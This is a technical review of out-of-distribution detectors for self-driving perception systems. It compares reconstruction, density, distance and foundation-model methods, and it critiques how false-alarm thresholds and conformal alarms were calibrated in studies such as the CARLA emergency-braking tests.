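This requires a new search for every frame, which later designs avoid by adding an encoder. Adversarial autoencoders, for example, combine the reconstruction error with the likelihood of the latent values, as Hodge and colleagues explain.

GANomaly compares latent encodings instead of pixels. Its generator encodes the image and rebuilds it, and a second encoder encodes the rebuilt version. The score is the distance between the two encodings. If the generator leaves out an unfamiliar object, the encodings should differ.

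Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, tested GANomaly on Berkeley DeepDrive, a set of real American driving images. They trained it on 6,239 images without riders, trains, motorcycles or bicycles, then tested it on 902 more of these and 957 images that contained at least one of the four. It flagged about half of each group as anomalous, which is no better than chance. A second version, which used the generator's encoder for both encoding steps, flagged 16 of the images without these objects and only 3 of the images with them.

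GANomaly's generator reconstructed a motorcycle as accurately as the rest of the scene, although it had never trained on one. The method worked well on handwritten digits when the researchers repeated the original experiment, but that success did not carry over to street scenes. The test was also difficult because some objects were tiny or hidden, and one image labelled as containing a train showed no visible train.

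The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.3%, but this is not a valid measure of the detector's performance because the researchers rescaled the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images separately. A detector on the road cannot do that without already knowing which images are unfamiliar.

### Flows and REDOUBT

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, turns data into a simple distribution through reversible steps. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) applies one to measures of image quality instead of pixels. The researchers trained it on Berkeley DeepDrive images. New images from the same set got high likelihoods, and the distributions for European recordings and CARLA images were clearly different. But a car doesn't need to tell real images from simulated ones, and the method may miss an unexpected object, such as a cow, in good light because the image quality is normal.

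Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REDOUBT*, monitor motion planning, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The planner's encoder summarises the positions of nearby vehicles, the map and the car's own state as a list of latent features. REDOUBT learns their distribution by flow matching, which trains a network to move random points step by step until they are distributed like the training features. To score a new scene, the program follows the path backwards from the scene's features z₁ to a starting point z₀:

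log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ div u(zₜ) dt

The first term is high if the starting point is common. In the second, u is the learned velocity at each point along the path, and its divergence, div u, measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart, which lowers the density. REDOUBT combines this log likelihood with the planner's confidence in its possible paths, and a low total marks a scene as OOD.

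The researchers tested four planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving for testing motion planners. They treated the more common half of its scenario types, which make up 95% of the data, as in-distribution and the rarer half as OOD. The average AUROCs were:

| Test | REDOUBT | Its likelihood alone | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.852 | 0.832 | 0.757 |
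| Simulation, other traffic does not react | 0.830 | 0.785 | 0.755 |
| Simulation, other traffic reacts | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.757 |

The likelihood alone beats the earlier methods in all three tests, so the improvement does not depend on the planner's confidence. REDOUBT adds only 3 to 11 milliseconds per scene. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary scenes, it missed between 55% and 61% of the OOD ones. It receives no camera images, so it cannot detect fog unless the fog changes the perception system's output.

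A second part of REDOUBT predicts collisions and departures from the road. Together, the two parts caught 90.5% of the cases that the researchers call potentially unsafe. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that raised an alarm on every scene would reach 100%, and because the researchers count every scene from a rare type as unsafe, even when the car drove through it without a violation.

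Predicting failures is a stricter test than recognising rare scenes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* examined one network that draws road maps and another that plans the car's path. Both networks' internal features could predict failures, but adding them did not necessarily improve a good monitor built without them, for example from the network's outputs. A team considering SSD or REDOUBT should therefore first build a simple monitor from the outputs, then check whether adding the feature score improves it.

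### Diffusion models

The usual diffusion-based detector adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and scores the image by the mean squared difference between the original and the result. If the model has learned only ordinary streets, it should replace a strange object with something ordinary. The amount of noise is hard to choose, because too little leaves the strange object in place and too much also changes the ordinary parts of the scene. *InvAD* (2025) avoids reconstruction by running the process from image to noise and checking whether the resulting noise is typical.

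Reconstruction error has the same weakness in diffusion models as in VAEs. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that diffusion models can reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. They add a second score based on how sensitive the model's internal features are, and report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier methods.

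In *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025) built a diffusion detector for off-road driving. They trained the model on images of vegetation, ground and sky, without buildings, people or vehicles. For a new image, the model generates a version that is probable under the training data but stays close to the original. In one example, the model blended a vehicle into the dirt behind it. The detector then compares the two versions and marks the regions that changed.

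Comparing pixel colours worked badly because the model also makes slight changes everywhere else. The researchers instead compared features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and averaged the differences over each object or region. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the detector finds most anomalous pixels with few false detections. On RUGD, a set of off-road images, the area was 0.709 with CLIP features and 0.302 with pixel colours.

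A much simpler method that generates no images came very close to the diffusion method, with an area under the curve of 0.705 on RUGD. It scored each pixel by the distance from its CLIP features to the nearest of 50,000 stored examples from the training images. On a second dataset, RELLIS, the diffusion method reached 0.568 and the best method without image generation reached 0.549. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the learned features, and little from generating an edited image.

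The method is also slow, taking about 18 seconds per image. A faster way of running the model takes 1.8 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. The method is therefore more practical for finding unusual objects in recorded drives than for giving warnings in a moving car.

### Infer3D

*Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to reconstruct a 3D object or scene from one image. The program encodes the image, generates a matching picture, converts that picture into a 3D model and renders the model. The OOD score is the error of this first rendering, measured by differences in both pixels and the features of an image network. If the score is high, the program starts a slow search for a better combination of latent values and camera position.

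Like likelihood regret, this score relies on the encoder representing unfamiliar images poorly, but it needs no refitting. A single pass takes about 0.29 seconds, and the full search takes close to three minutes.

In tests with unfamiliar camera angles, the AUROC was 0.972 for pictures of fire hydrants and 0.961 for vases. For indoor scenes distorted by a fisheye lens, it was 0.997. Reconstruction error may work so well here because the training images vary little and the shifts are large. A model that has only learned to generate upright hydrants cannot easily reconstruct a tilted one. Street scenes vary far more, and reconstruction error is much less reliable on them.

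The researchers did not test driving images. On a car, the nearest equivalent to their shifts would be a camera knocked out of position or fitted with the wrong lens. They also chose the threshold using five familiar and five unfamiliar objects, so the detector had examples of the shift before the test. An engineer who does not know what shift to expect would have to set the threshold from ordinary images alone.

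## The 2021 CARLA comparison and the benchmarks since

Goyal and colleagues computed reconstruction error, likelihood regret and SSD scores for driving images and compared them with the errors of a depth-estimation network. They trained the VAE on data similar to the depth network's, so an image unlike the VAE's training data was likely to be unlike the depth network's too. Later papers cite the study as Hell et al., after another of its authors. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* that Goyal and colleagues' experiments used the CARLA simulator.

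Reconstruction error could not separate in-distribution images from OOD ones "across all scenarios", which may mean that it failed in every scenario or only in some. The second reading fits better with Feng and colleagues' results, where a similar score detected rain well on one data set and did worse than chance on another. Likelihood regret and SSD both did "fairly well" and were highly correlated with the depth network's error, so the researchers consider them promising for monitoring a driving system's reliability.

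The study's abstract describes these results without AUROCs, correlation coefficients or a list of scenarios. It ranks likelihood regret and SSD above reconstruction error, but not against each other. It also does not specify how closely reconstruction error followed the depth error.

The comparison between reconstruction error and likelihood regret is the most informative because both scores come from a VAE. If they came from the same VAE, the difference in performance must be due to the score, not the network's size or training. SSD uses a different network, so its lead over reconstruction error could be due to better features, the distance measure or more careful tuning.

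The study gives good reason to doubt reconstruction error as a default choice, but it tested only three detectors in one simulator, so it is a weak basis for choosing between the other two. It also covers only one perception task, and a score that tracks errors on one task may not track errors on another. For example, a depth network may correctly judge the distance to a cow without ever having seen one, while an object detector with no category for cows cannot classify it.

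### What the correlation with depth error shows

OOD score and depth error can be highly correlated because a stronger shift raises both. Suppose four frames in clear weather have scores of 1 or 2 and depth errors of 1 or 2 metres, in every combination. Four frames in fog have scores of 8 or 9 and errors of 8 or 9 metres, again in every combination. The correlation is 0.98 over all eight frames but zero within each kind of weather. The score distinguishes fog from clear weather but does not help identify which foggy frames have the largest depth errors.

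That may be enough for a car that only has to hand over control in fog, but not for one that should keep driving whenever the depth estimates are still good. Testers can find out which kind of score they have by computing the correlation separately at each weather setting. They should also include harmless shifts, on which a useful reliability monitor would not raise an alarm.

A year before the CARLA study, *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* reported a better result for reconstruction. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the same data as a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows. They found that the quality of the autoencoder's reconstructions predicted the segmentation network's performance well. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is the reconstruction error on a reversed logarithmic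 scale. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and 0.001 gives 30.

They then improved on the raw figure by storing the distribution of these values for the training images and measuring how far the distribution for new images is from it. They used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. This should help with fog, which VAEs often reconstruct too well. If training images average 25 decibels and foggy ones 30, an alarm for poor reconstruction would not go off, but the earth mover's distance is at least 5 decibels. The method needs a group of images, so it is better suited to checking a stretch of road than to warning about one frame.

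Henriksson and colleagues tested on real images whether a distance score identifies a network's mistakes. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities. For each of 19 classes, such as road or pedestrian, they fitted a bell curve to the network's outputs for up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They scored each new pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the curve of the class that the network had chosen, and discarded pixels above a threshold. They then measured two things:

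- risk, which is 1 minus the intersection over union of the remaining pixels;
- coverage, which is the share of labelled pixels that remain.

The researchers set an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. On new Cityscapes images, the three networks had an intersection over union between 0.801 and 0.825, or a risk of 17.5% to 20%, so they would fail the requirement even on familiar streets if they kept every pixel. Discarding distant pixels greatly reduced the risk, including on images from other data sets recorded in Germany, the United States and Israel.

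This is better evidence than a correlation across weather settings, because the researchers measured the errors that remained after the detector had acted. But the coverage requirement counts all pixels equally. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high fills 0.2% of a Cityscapes image, so a detector could discard every pedestrian in the scene and still easily meet the requirement. Some of the risk on the other data sets may also come from different labelling rules rather than the networks.

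### Features from foundation models

In 2025, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* tested a method similar to SSD on a wider range of shifts. The researchers used vision foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large and varied image collections, instead of training a feature network on driving images. They ran the Cityscapes training images through each network, modelled the distribution of the features, and gave new images a high OOD score if their features were improbable under that distribution or far from those of the training images.

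The study tested 19 versions of four networks, CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO (an object detector that accepts text descriptions), each with five ways of modelling the features. Two of these use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. One averages the similarity between the new image and every training image. The other compares the new image only with the mean of the training features, which is much faster. The remaining three are a mixture of bell curves, a normalizing flow, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training features.

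The researchers rule out the first method for real-time use because it needs a comparison with every training image. A small change removes the problem. If each training image's features fᵢ are first scaled to length 1, then for a new image with features f, also of length 1,

(1/n) Σ f·fᵢ = f·m, where m = (1/n) Σ fᵢ

An engineer can therefore store the single list m and get exactly the same scores from one multiplication per feature.

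The researchers also ran seven existing detectors on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. This table gives the AUROCs of two of them and of three feature-based combinations:

| Detector | Real obstacles on the road | Objects added by an image generator | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO features, normalizing flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
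| CLIP features (ResNet-50), bell curves | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet features (ResNet-50), bell curves | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

GradNorm scores an image by the gradients inside the segmentation network. KNN uses the distance from an image's features to the nearest training features. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, but much smaller than the collection used to train CLIP.

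The researchers conclude that foundation models are clearly superior, but the two ResNet-50 rows support this only for unfamiliar objects. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet detected fog and rain better than the one trained with CLIP. GradNorm detected fog and rain almost perfectly but did no better than chance on generated objects. A team worried mainly about weather therefore has options that need less computation than a foundation model, although GradNorm requires access to the driving network's internals.

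The top row also has an advantage because the researchers picked it as the best of 95 combinations on these test sets, while the seven existing detectors ran on one segmentation network each time. On a new kind of shift, the winning combination would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests. Its performance also depends heavily on the choice of density model. On the generated objects, Grounding DINO's features scored 0.99 with the flow but only 0.60 with average similarity, while the largest CLIP network scored 0.93 or 0.94 with all five methods.

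The result for real obstacles is surprisingly good for a score computed on the whole image, since most of the obstacles, such as traffic cones and lost cargo, are small. The obstacle images come from Lost and Found, a data set recorded in German cities under conditions similar to those of Cityscapes. But the normal images come from Cityscapes itself, so every OOD image also comes from a different drive, and the detector may be responding partly to the change of drive. Scoring empty-road frames from the Lost and Found drives would show whether it is.

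Weak shifts were much harder to detect. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the best combination missed none of the dense-fog images but 36% of the light-fog ones. The largest CLIP network with a flow missed 21% of the dense-fog images and 67% of the light-fog ones. A car driving into gradually thickening fog would therefore get its warning late, though the delay matters less if the perception network still works well in light fog.

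The researchers also checked whether the score can be used to find images that a network handles badly. They ran three segmentation networks, trained on Cityscapes, on images of Indian roads and kept only the images that the detector scored as least out-of-distribution.

| Share of Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
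| 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The figures are mean intersection over union, averaged over the classes. Every image in this test is OOD, so the test largely avoids the weakness of a correlation that mixes clear and shifted images. The score still predicted which images the networks would handle better, even though it was computed without access to the networks. But discarding three quarters of the images raised mean intersection over union by only four to six percentage points, and a car that rejected that share of its camera images could rarely drive itself.

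The choice of network may depend on speed. The preprint version of *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* reports that the Grounding DINO network in the top row processed 16 full-size images per second on a data-centre graphics card, against 64 for the smallest CLIP network. At 16 images per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 metres between scores. That is acceptable, but a car's own computer may be slower and must also run other networks. The researchers suggest shrinking the images or scoring only some of the frames.

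### Attacks and damaged cameras

Most earlier studies of OOD detection for driving covered few types of detector, often only those based on reconstruction. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares nine detectors from four families: reconstruction, density, distance and GAN. A program altered simulated and real driving images to add bad weather and adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network. The researchers measured each detector's AUROC, F1 score at five thresholds, area under the precision-recall curve, and computing time.

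Distance-based detectors performed best, followed closely by density-based ones, while GAN-based and reconstruction-based detectors performed inconsistently. The abstract gives this ranking without scores. It also does not name the simulator, so the study can't be counted as a second test on CARLA.

Each altered image shows the same street as its original, so a detector cannot score well by recognising a different location. But a weather filter repeats the same visual pattern in every image, unlike real weather, and a detector may easily detect that pattern. The attacks test a different kind of change, which few drivers will encounter. A detector that measures distance between features is well suited to detecting an attack designed to push a network's features in an unusual direction.

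Camera faults are far more common than attacks. In *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems*, which Christian Huber presented, researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz tested detectors on images with sensor degradation, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur. They found weaknesses in every method. Changing even single pixels, as happens when a sensor ages, could noticeably change detection performance.

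Reconstruction error should be one of the scores that a dead pixel directly affects least. In an 800 by 600 image, one pixel that is wrong by the full range in all three colours adds about 0.000002 to the mean squared error, where a typical image might score 0.01. A network that computes features can amplify such a change, because each layer combines and rescales the values from the one before. Reconstruction error is not necessarily the better detector, though. Robustness to a dead pixel and sensitivity to an unfamiliar scene are separate properties, so a team has to test both.

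A dead pixel is also permanent. If it raises the score slightly, it does so in every later frame, and a threshold that suited the new camera may produce false alarms for as long as the camera is in use. An engineer can test for this before deployment by blacking out a few pixels in the normal test images, rescoring them and counting how many cross the threshold. The test is worth repeating with the image compression and resizing that the car will use.

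### Where the rankings agree

| Study | Data | Detectors | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | CARLA | Reconstruction error, likelihood regret, SSD | Likelihood regret and SSD above reconstruction error |
| Henriksson and colleagues | Real images from four data sets | Mahalanobis distance on segmentation outputs | None, as they tested one detector; it reduced errors on all data |
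| *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* | Real images, some with artificial weather or objects | Foundation models with five ways of modelling features; seven existing detectors | Grounding DINO with a flow first; GradNorm strong on weather only; KNN weak |
| *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* | Simulated and real images with generated weather and attacks | Nine, from four families | Distance, then density; reconstruction and GANs less steady |
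| *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* | Camera images with faults, dirt, weather and blur | Several recent methods | None given; weaknesses in all |

The studies agree most clearly about autoencoders. Reconstruction error came last in the 2021 study, and reconstruction-based detectors performed inconsistently in the 2026 one. The foundation-model benchmark used autoencoders trained on Cityscapes as feature networks and did not test reconstruction error. These autoencoders had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77 on real obstacles and between 0.52 and 0.63 on artificial rain, across four latent sizes and all five ways of modelling the features. So an autoencoder trained only on driving images seems to provide weak features as well as an unreliable reconstruction score.

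Distance-based detectors performed best in 2026, yet KNN, which is one of them, scored between 0.42 and 0.68 in the foundation-model benchmark. The features explain most of this apparent conflict. KNN used features from a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 design, and scored 0.68 on real obstacles and 0.42 on artificial rain. Average similarity, which also compares an image with the training images, reached 0.85 and 0.76 on the same tests with features from CLIP's ResNet-50. A segmentation network learns to give road pixels the same label in sun and rain, so its features may have lost the information that a detector needs. The term "distance-based" describes how a detector scores an image but not which features it uses, and results with one set of features are weak evidence about results with another.

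Distance-based methods narrowly outperformed density-based ones in the 2026 study, but that lead should not decide the choice between them either, because the two families overlap in methods such as SSD with a single cluster.

The foundation-model benchmark mentions likelihood regret's good result in 2021 but does not test the method, and the 2026 abstract lists families without naming the nine detectors. The evidence that likelihood regret outperforms reconstruction error on driving images therefore comes mainly from Goyal and colleagues' study. SSD has more support because the later benchmarks favour its general approach of modelling learned features, even where they do not test SSD itself.

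Researchers also disagree about whether to score pixels or whole images. Genilotti and colleagues concluded that pixel-level detectors work well on roads. The foundation-model benchmark's appendix argues that they mark too many ordinary regions as strange, and shows example images from one leading method. Both can be right, depending on how the detector is used. A full-size Cityscapes image has 2.1 million pixels, so a detector that wrongly marks one in 100,000 still marks about 21 in every image. That error rate is excellent for locating an obstacle, but it makes the detector useless for an alarm that any single pixel can set off.

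### From simulated to real images

An engineer has to retrain a CARLA-trained detector on real images of normal driving and set a new threshold before it will work on a real car, because every real photograph differs from the simulator's images in texture, noise and light. In the other direction, Hornauer and colleagues' detector, trained on German roads, treated computer-generated streets as OOD, and would presumably do the same with a CARLA street in perfect weather. The simulator might still show which type of detector to choose.

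The 2026 benchmark gives the most direct support for this, because distance-based detectors ranked highest on both simulated and real images. But a program generated the weather in both cases, so the study does not show whether the ranking holds in real rain.

Feng and colleagues' results show that the ranking of detectors can reverse even when the artificial rain stays much the same. Their optical-flow detector easily beat reconstruction error on simulated streets but did slightly worse than it on real ones, perhaps because the real images were darker and the white rain stood out more. A difference in average brightness between two sets of real recordings could have the same effect, so this explanation doesn't depend on how realistic the simulator is.

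The foundation-model benchmark contains no CARLA images, but it does allow a comparison of artificial and real weather. The real images come from ACDC, a data set that pairs each picture taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with one of the same place in clear conditions. These are the shares of OOD images that four of the networks missed, each with a normalizing flow and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images:

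| Network | Artificial rain | Real rain | Dense artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (larger version) | 0% | 35% | 0% | 8% |
| CLIP (largest ResNet) | 4% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0% | 58% | 9% | 35% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 37% | 67% | 70% | 59% |

DINO detected all of the artificial rain but less than half of the real rain. When the eight networks in the benchmark's main comparison are ranked by the share they detected, the rank correlation between artificial and real weather is about 0.6 for fog and 0.2 for rain, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These figures are imprecise because there are only eight networks, and several are closely related. Still, someone who chose a detector by its results on artificial rain could easily have picked a poor one for real rain, while results on artificial fog would have been a fairly good guide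 to real fog.

The researchers attribute the gap to drops on the lens, which appear in the artificial rain, while the real pictures show only wet streets and falling rain. The detectors seem to react more strongly to changes at the camera than to changes in the scene, which is consistent with their sensitivity to single pixels in the Linz experiments. However, the normal images also came from different datasets, Cityscapes for artificial weather and ACDC's clear-weather pictures for real weather, so the gap does not measure the realism of the rain alone.

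Some methods face practical obstacles regardless of their accuracy. For example, the coarse labels of real recordings were a problem for the detector in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Methods that need only unlabelled images of normal driving, such as SSD or a foundation model with a flow, avoid this problem.

A team can test whether CARLA results transfer to its own car with a fairly small set of real images. It would drive a few routes in clear weather and again in rain or fog, pair the images as ACDC does, and set up similar conditions in CARLA. It would then train each candidate detector twice, once on normal simulated images and once on normal real ones, and count how often the bad-weather image scores higher than its clear-weather partner. If the detectors rank in the same order on simulated and real images in fog, CARLA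 is a reasonable place to compare further variants in fog, but that result would not justify relying on it for rain.

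## Turning a score into an alarm

A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise far too many alarms. A camera running at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a false positive rate of 1% per frame means 720 false alarms an hour. Successive frames look alike, so many of these alarms would come in runs. But even if each run lasted a second, the detector would raise 36 separate false alarms an hour.

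AUROC hides this because it covers all thresholds, including many that no car could use. Feng and colleagues' version of the reconstruction detector had an AUROC of 0.871 on nuScenes images with artificial rain. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the rainy images, its precision was 0.653, so it also flagged about half of the ordinary ones. An improvement at a usable threshold can also barely change AUROC. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for networks that detect objects in 3D. Its AUROC varied by only 0.005 among versions that used two to eight frames. At 95% recall, its false alarm rate fell from 0.826 with one frame to 0.774 with eight, which is still too high to be useful.

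Two figures describe an alarm better: the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving, and the detection delay, the time from the start of a shift to the alarm. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

### Thresholds from normal drives

The simplest method is to score frames from normal drives that the detector did not train on and set the threshold at a high percentile of their scores. If 1% of those frames score above the threshold, about 1% of frames on similar drives will too. The method needs no OOD images, but it does need a lot of normal driving. For example, one hour of recordings is too little to confirm a rate of at most one false alarm in ten hours.

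Using one score per drive avoids treating similar frames as independent. The engineer records the highest score in each of n normal drives, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold. The chance of any false alarm during a new drive is at most δ, provided the new drive comes from the same conditions and lasts no longer than the others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this kind of calibration for robots, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses it to set an OOD threshold from in-distribution data alone.

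With 99 drives and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of the 99 maximum scores. At most one drive in 20 should then contain a false alarm, or roughly one drive every three hours if each lasts ten minutes. At least 19 drives are needed for δ = 5%, and 99 for δ = 1%.

### Conformal p-values

A raw score of 0.013 means nothing by itself. A conformal p-value converts it into a rank among the scores of n normal images set aside for calibration:

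p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

If 101 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 102/2,041, or about 0.05. For any level ε, a normal image has a probability of at most ε of getting a p below ε, whatever score the detector uses. This requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

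An alarm at p < 0.01 would therefore still go off up to 720 times an hour. The size of the calibration set also limits how small a p-value can be. With 2,040 images, the smallest possible value is 1/2,041, and an alarm set to that value would still go off about 35 times an hour on normal frames. A usable alarm has to combine several p-values.

### Accumulating evidence

One way to combine them is a martingale, which works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. If they are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the game is fair and the fortune has no tendency to grow. Cai and Koutsoukos use the simple mixture martingale, which averages over bets of different boldness ε:

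M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

For a single p-value, this is (1/p − 1 + ln p) / (ln p)². A p-value of 0.01 gives about 4.45, and 0.5 gives about 0.64. Several small p-values together have a much larger effect. Ten values of 0.01 give about 180 million, while ten values of 0.5 give about 0.2.

Ville's inequality states that, in a fair game, the chance of the fortune ever reaching 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% however long the monitor runs. But a gambler who has lost money during a long normal drive must win it back before the alarm can sound, so a shift late in the drive takes longer to detect.

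The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this problem by never falling below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ)

Here xₜ is the evidence from frame t, and δ is now an allowance that the program subtracts at every frame. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ, and S then resets to zero. Cai and Koutsoukos use log M as the evidence because M becomes very large.

In one of their settings, δ is 6 and τ is 156. With natural logarithms, ten p-values of 0.5 give a log M of −1.6, so S stays at zero. Ten p-values of 0.01 give a log M of 19, so each such frame adds 13 to S. That is too little for one frame to trigger the alarm, which goes off after about 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

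### The braking test in CARLA

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors for the emergency braking system described at the start. Both used the perception network's 8,160 training images, plus 2,040 more for calibration. The VAE detector reconstructs each camera image N times from different random latent values. It converts the squared error of each reconstruction into a p-value, combines the N p-values into a single value M, and passes log M to a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test.

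The other detector uses deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), a one-class method that learns from normal examples only. Its network turns each image into a list of numbers and learns to place normal images close to a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre. Like SSD, it measures distance between learned features, but it trains the network specifically to pull normal images together.

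1. Train an ordinary autoencoder on normal images, and copy its encoder into the new network.
2. Run the training images through the network once, and fix c at the average output.
3. Train the network to reduce the average squared distance from c, with a penalty on large weights.

The network could reach a distance of zero by mapping every image to c. To prevent this, deep SVDD leaves out bias terms, the constants that a network normally adds in each layer, and avoids activation functions whose output has an upper or lower limit. Deep SVDD cannot generate variations of an image, so each frame gives only one p-value. The detector combines the p-values of the last N frames and raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold, without a CUSUM.

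The researchers ran 200 braking episodes in which rain started between 0 and 10 and rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame for a few seconds. It stayed within the training range, up to 20, in 108 episodes and exceeded it in 92. Neither detector missed any of the 92. The table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms for each N, and the shortest delay where two settings tied:

| Detector | N | Episodes with a false alarm | Average delay | Median time per frame |
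|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 of 108 | 19.8 frames | 19 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 18.7 frames | 37 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 of 108 | 18.5 frames | 75 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 of 108 | 20.9 frames | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 17.8 frames | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 13.3 frames | 2 ms |

At 20 frames a second, the shortest delays are 0.92 seconds for the VAE and 0.66 seconds for deep SVDD, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 23 and 17 metres. The rain rises by only 2 to 9 points in 18 frames, so these delays are short for such a gradual change in conditions.

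One normal episode shows how a false alarm could arise. The car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly, so the p-values dropped and the running sum rose until the sign was out of view. Deep SVDD reacted less, which the researchers attribute to its sliding window. A road with many signs close together would be a harder test.

### Painted lines

In the painted-line experiment, the detectors monitored a network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from camera images. The detectors trained on normal right turns, left turns and straight driving, at noon under clear or cloudy skies. The test used 105 episodes of a right turn, with two black lines in different positions and at different angles. The detectors flagged all 105 episodes, including the 36 that did not end in a crash.

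All 105 of these episodes contained an attack, so the result gives no false alarm rate. A detector that raised an alarm on every frame would also have flagged them all. The researchers leave open whether the images alone can show which attacks will cause a crash.

### How well the claims hold up

Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the p-values from several reconstructions of one image are independent. But the VAE makes all the reconstructions from that image, and the program compares them all with it. If the image contains a road sign the VAE cannot rebuild, all the errors will be high.

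Suppose a normal image is among the 5% hardest to rebuild and all ten reconstructions get a p-value of 0.05, which makes M about 2,100. If the p-values were independent, M would reach that level on at most one normal image in 2,100, but here it does so on one in 20. Extra reconstructions therefore mostly repeat the same evidence, which may be why going from 10 to 20 reconstructions shortened the average delay by only 0.2 frames.

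Deep SVDD has a similar problem with successive frames, whose p-values may not be independent. The researchers acknowledge this but assume that the frames in a short window are exchangeable. With N = 10, the alarm threshold for log M was 14, or an M of 1.2 million. If the p-values were independent, a false alarm would occur at most about once in 17 hours. If all ten frames shared the same p-value, a value just under 0.02 would trigger an alarm, and about one normal image in 50 has a p-value that low. The actual false alarm rate is probably between these extremes, since the p-values in the researchers' normal example varied widely.

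The published p-value formula is also flawed because it omits the +1. An image that scores higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of zero, which makes M infinite. A program needs the +1 or some other lower limit on the p-value to prevent one such frame from triggering the alarm.

A threshold found by experiment can compensate for all this, but the false alarm rate then depends on the experiment rather than the theory. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames. They report no separate episodes for tuning, so they probably tuned on the same 200 episodes they used for testing. The results depend on these settings. With N = 5, raising the deep SVDD threshold from 8 to 9 reduced the false alarms from two to one but lengthened the delay from 15 frames to 21.

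The test was also short. The normal episode that the paper describes in detail lasted 7 seconds. If that was typical, the 108 normal episodes contain less than 13 minutes of driving. Even without the tuning problem, a detector that raised no false alarms in 13 minutes could still have a true rate of up to 14 an hour, at 95% confidence.

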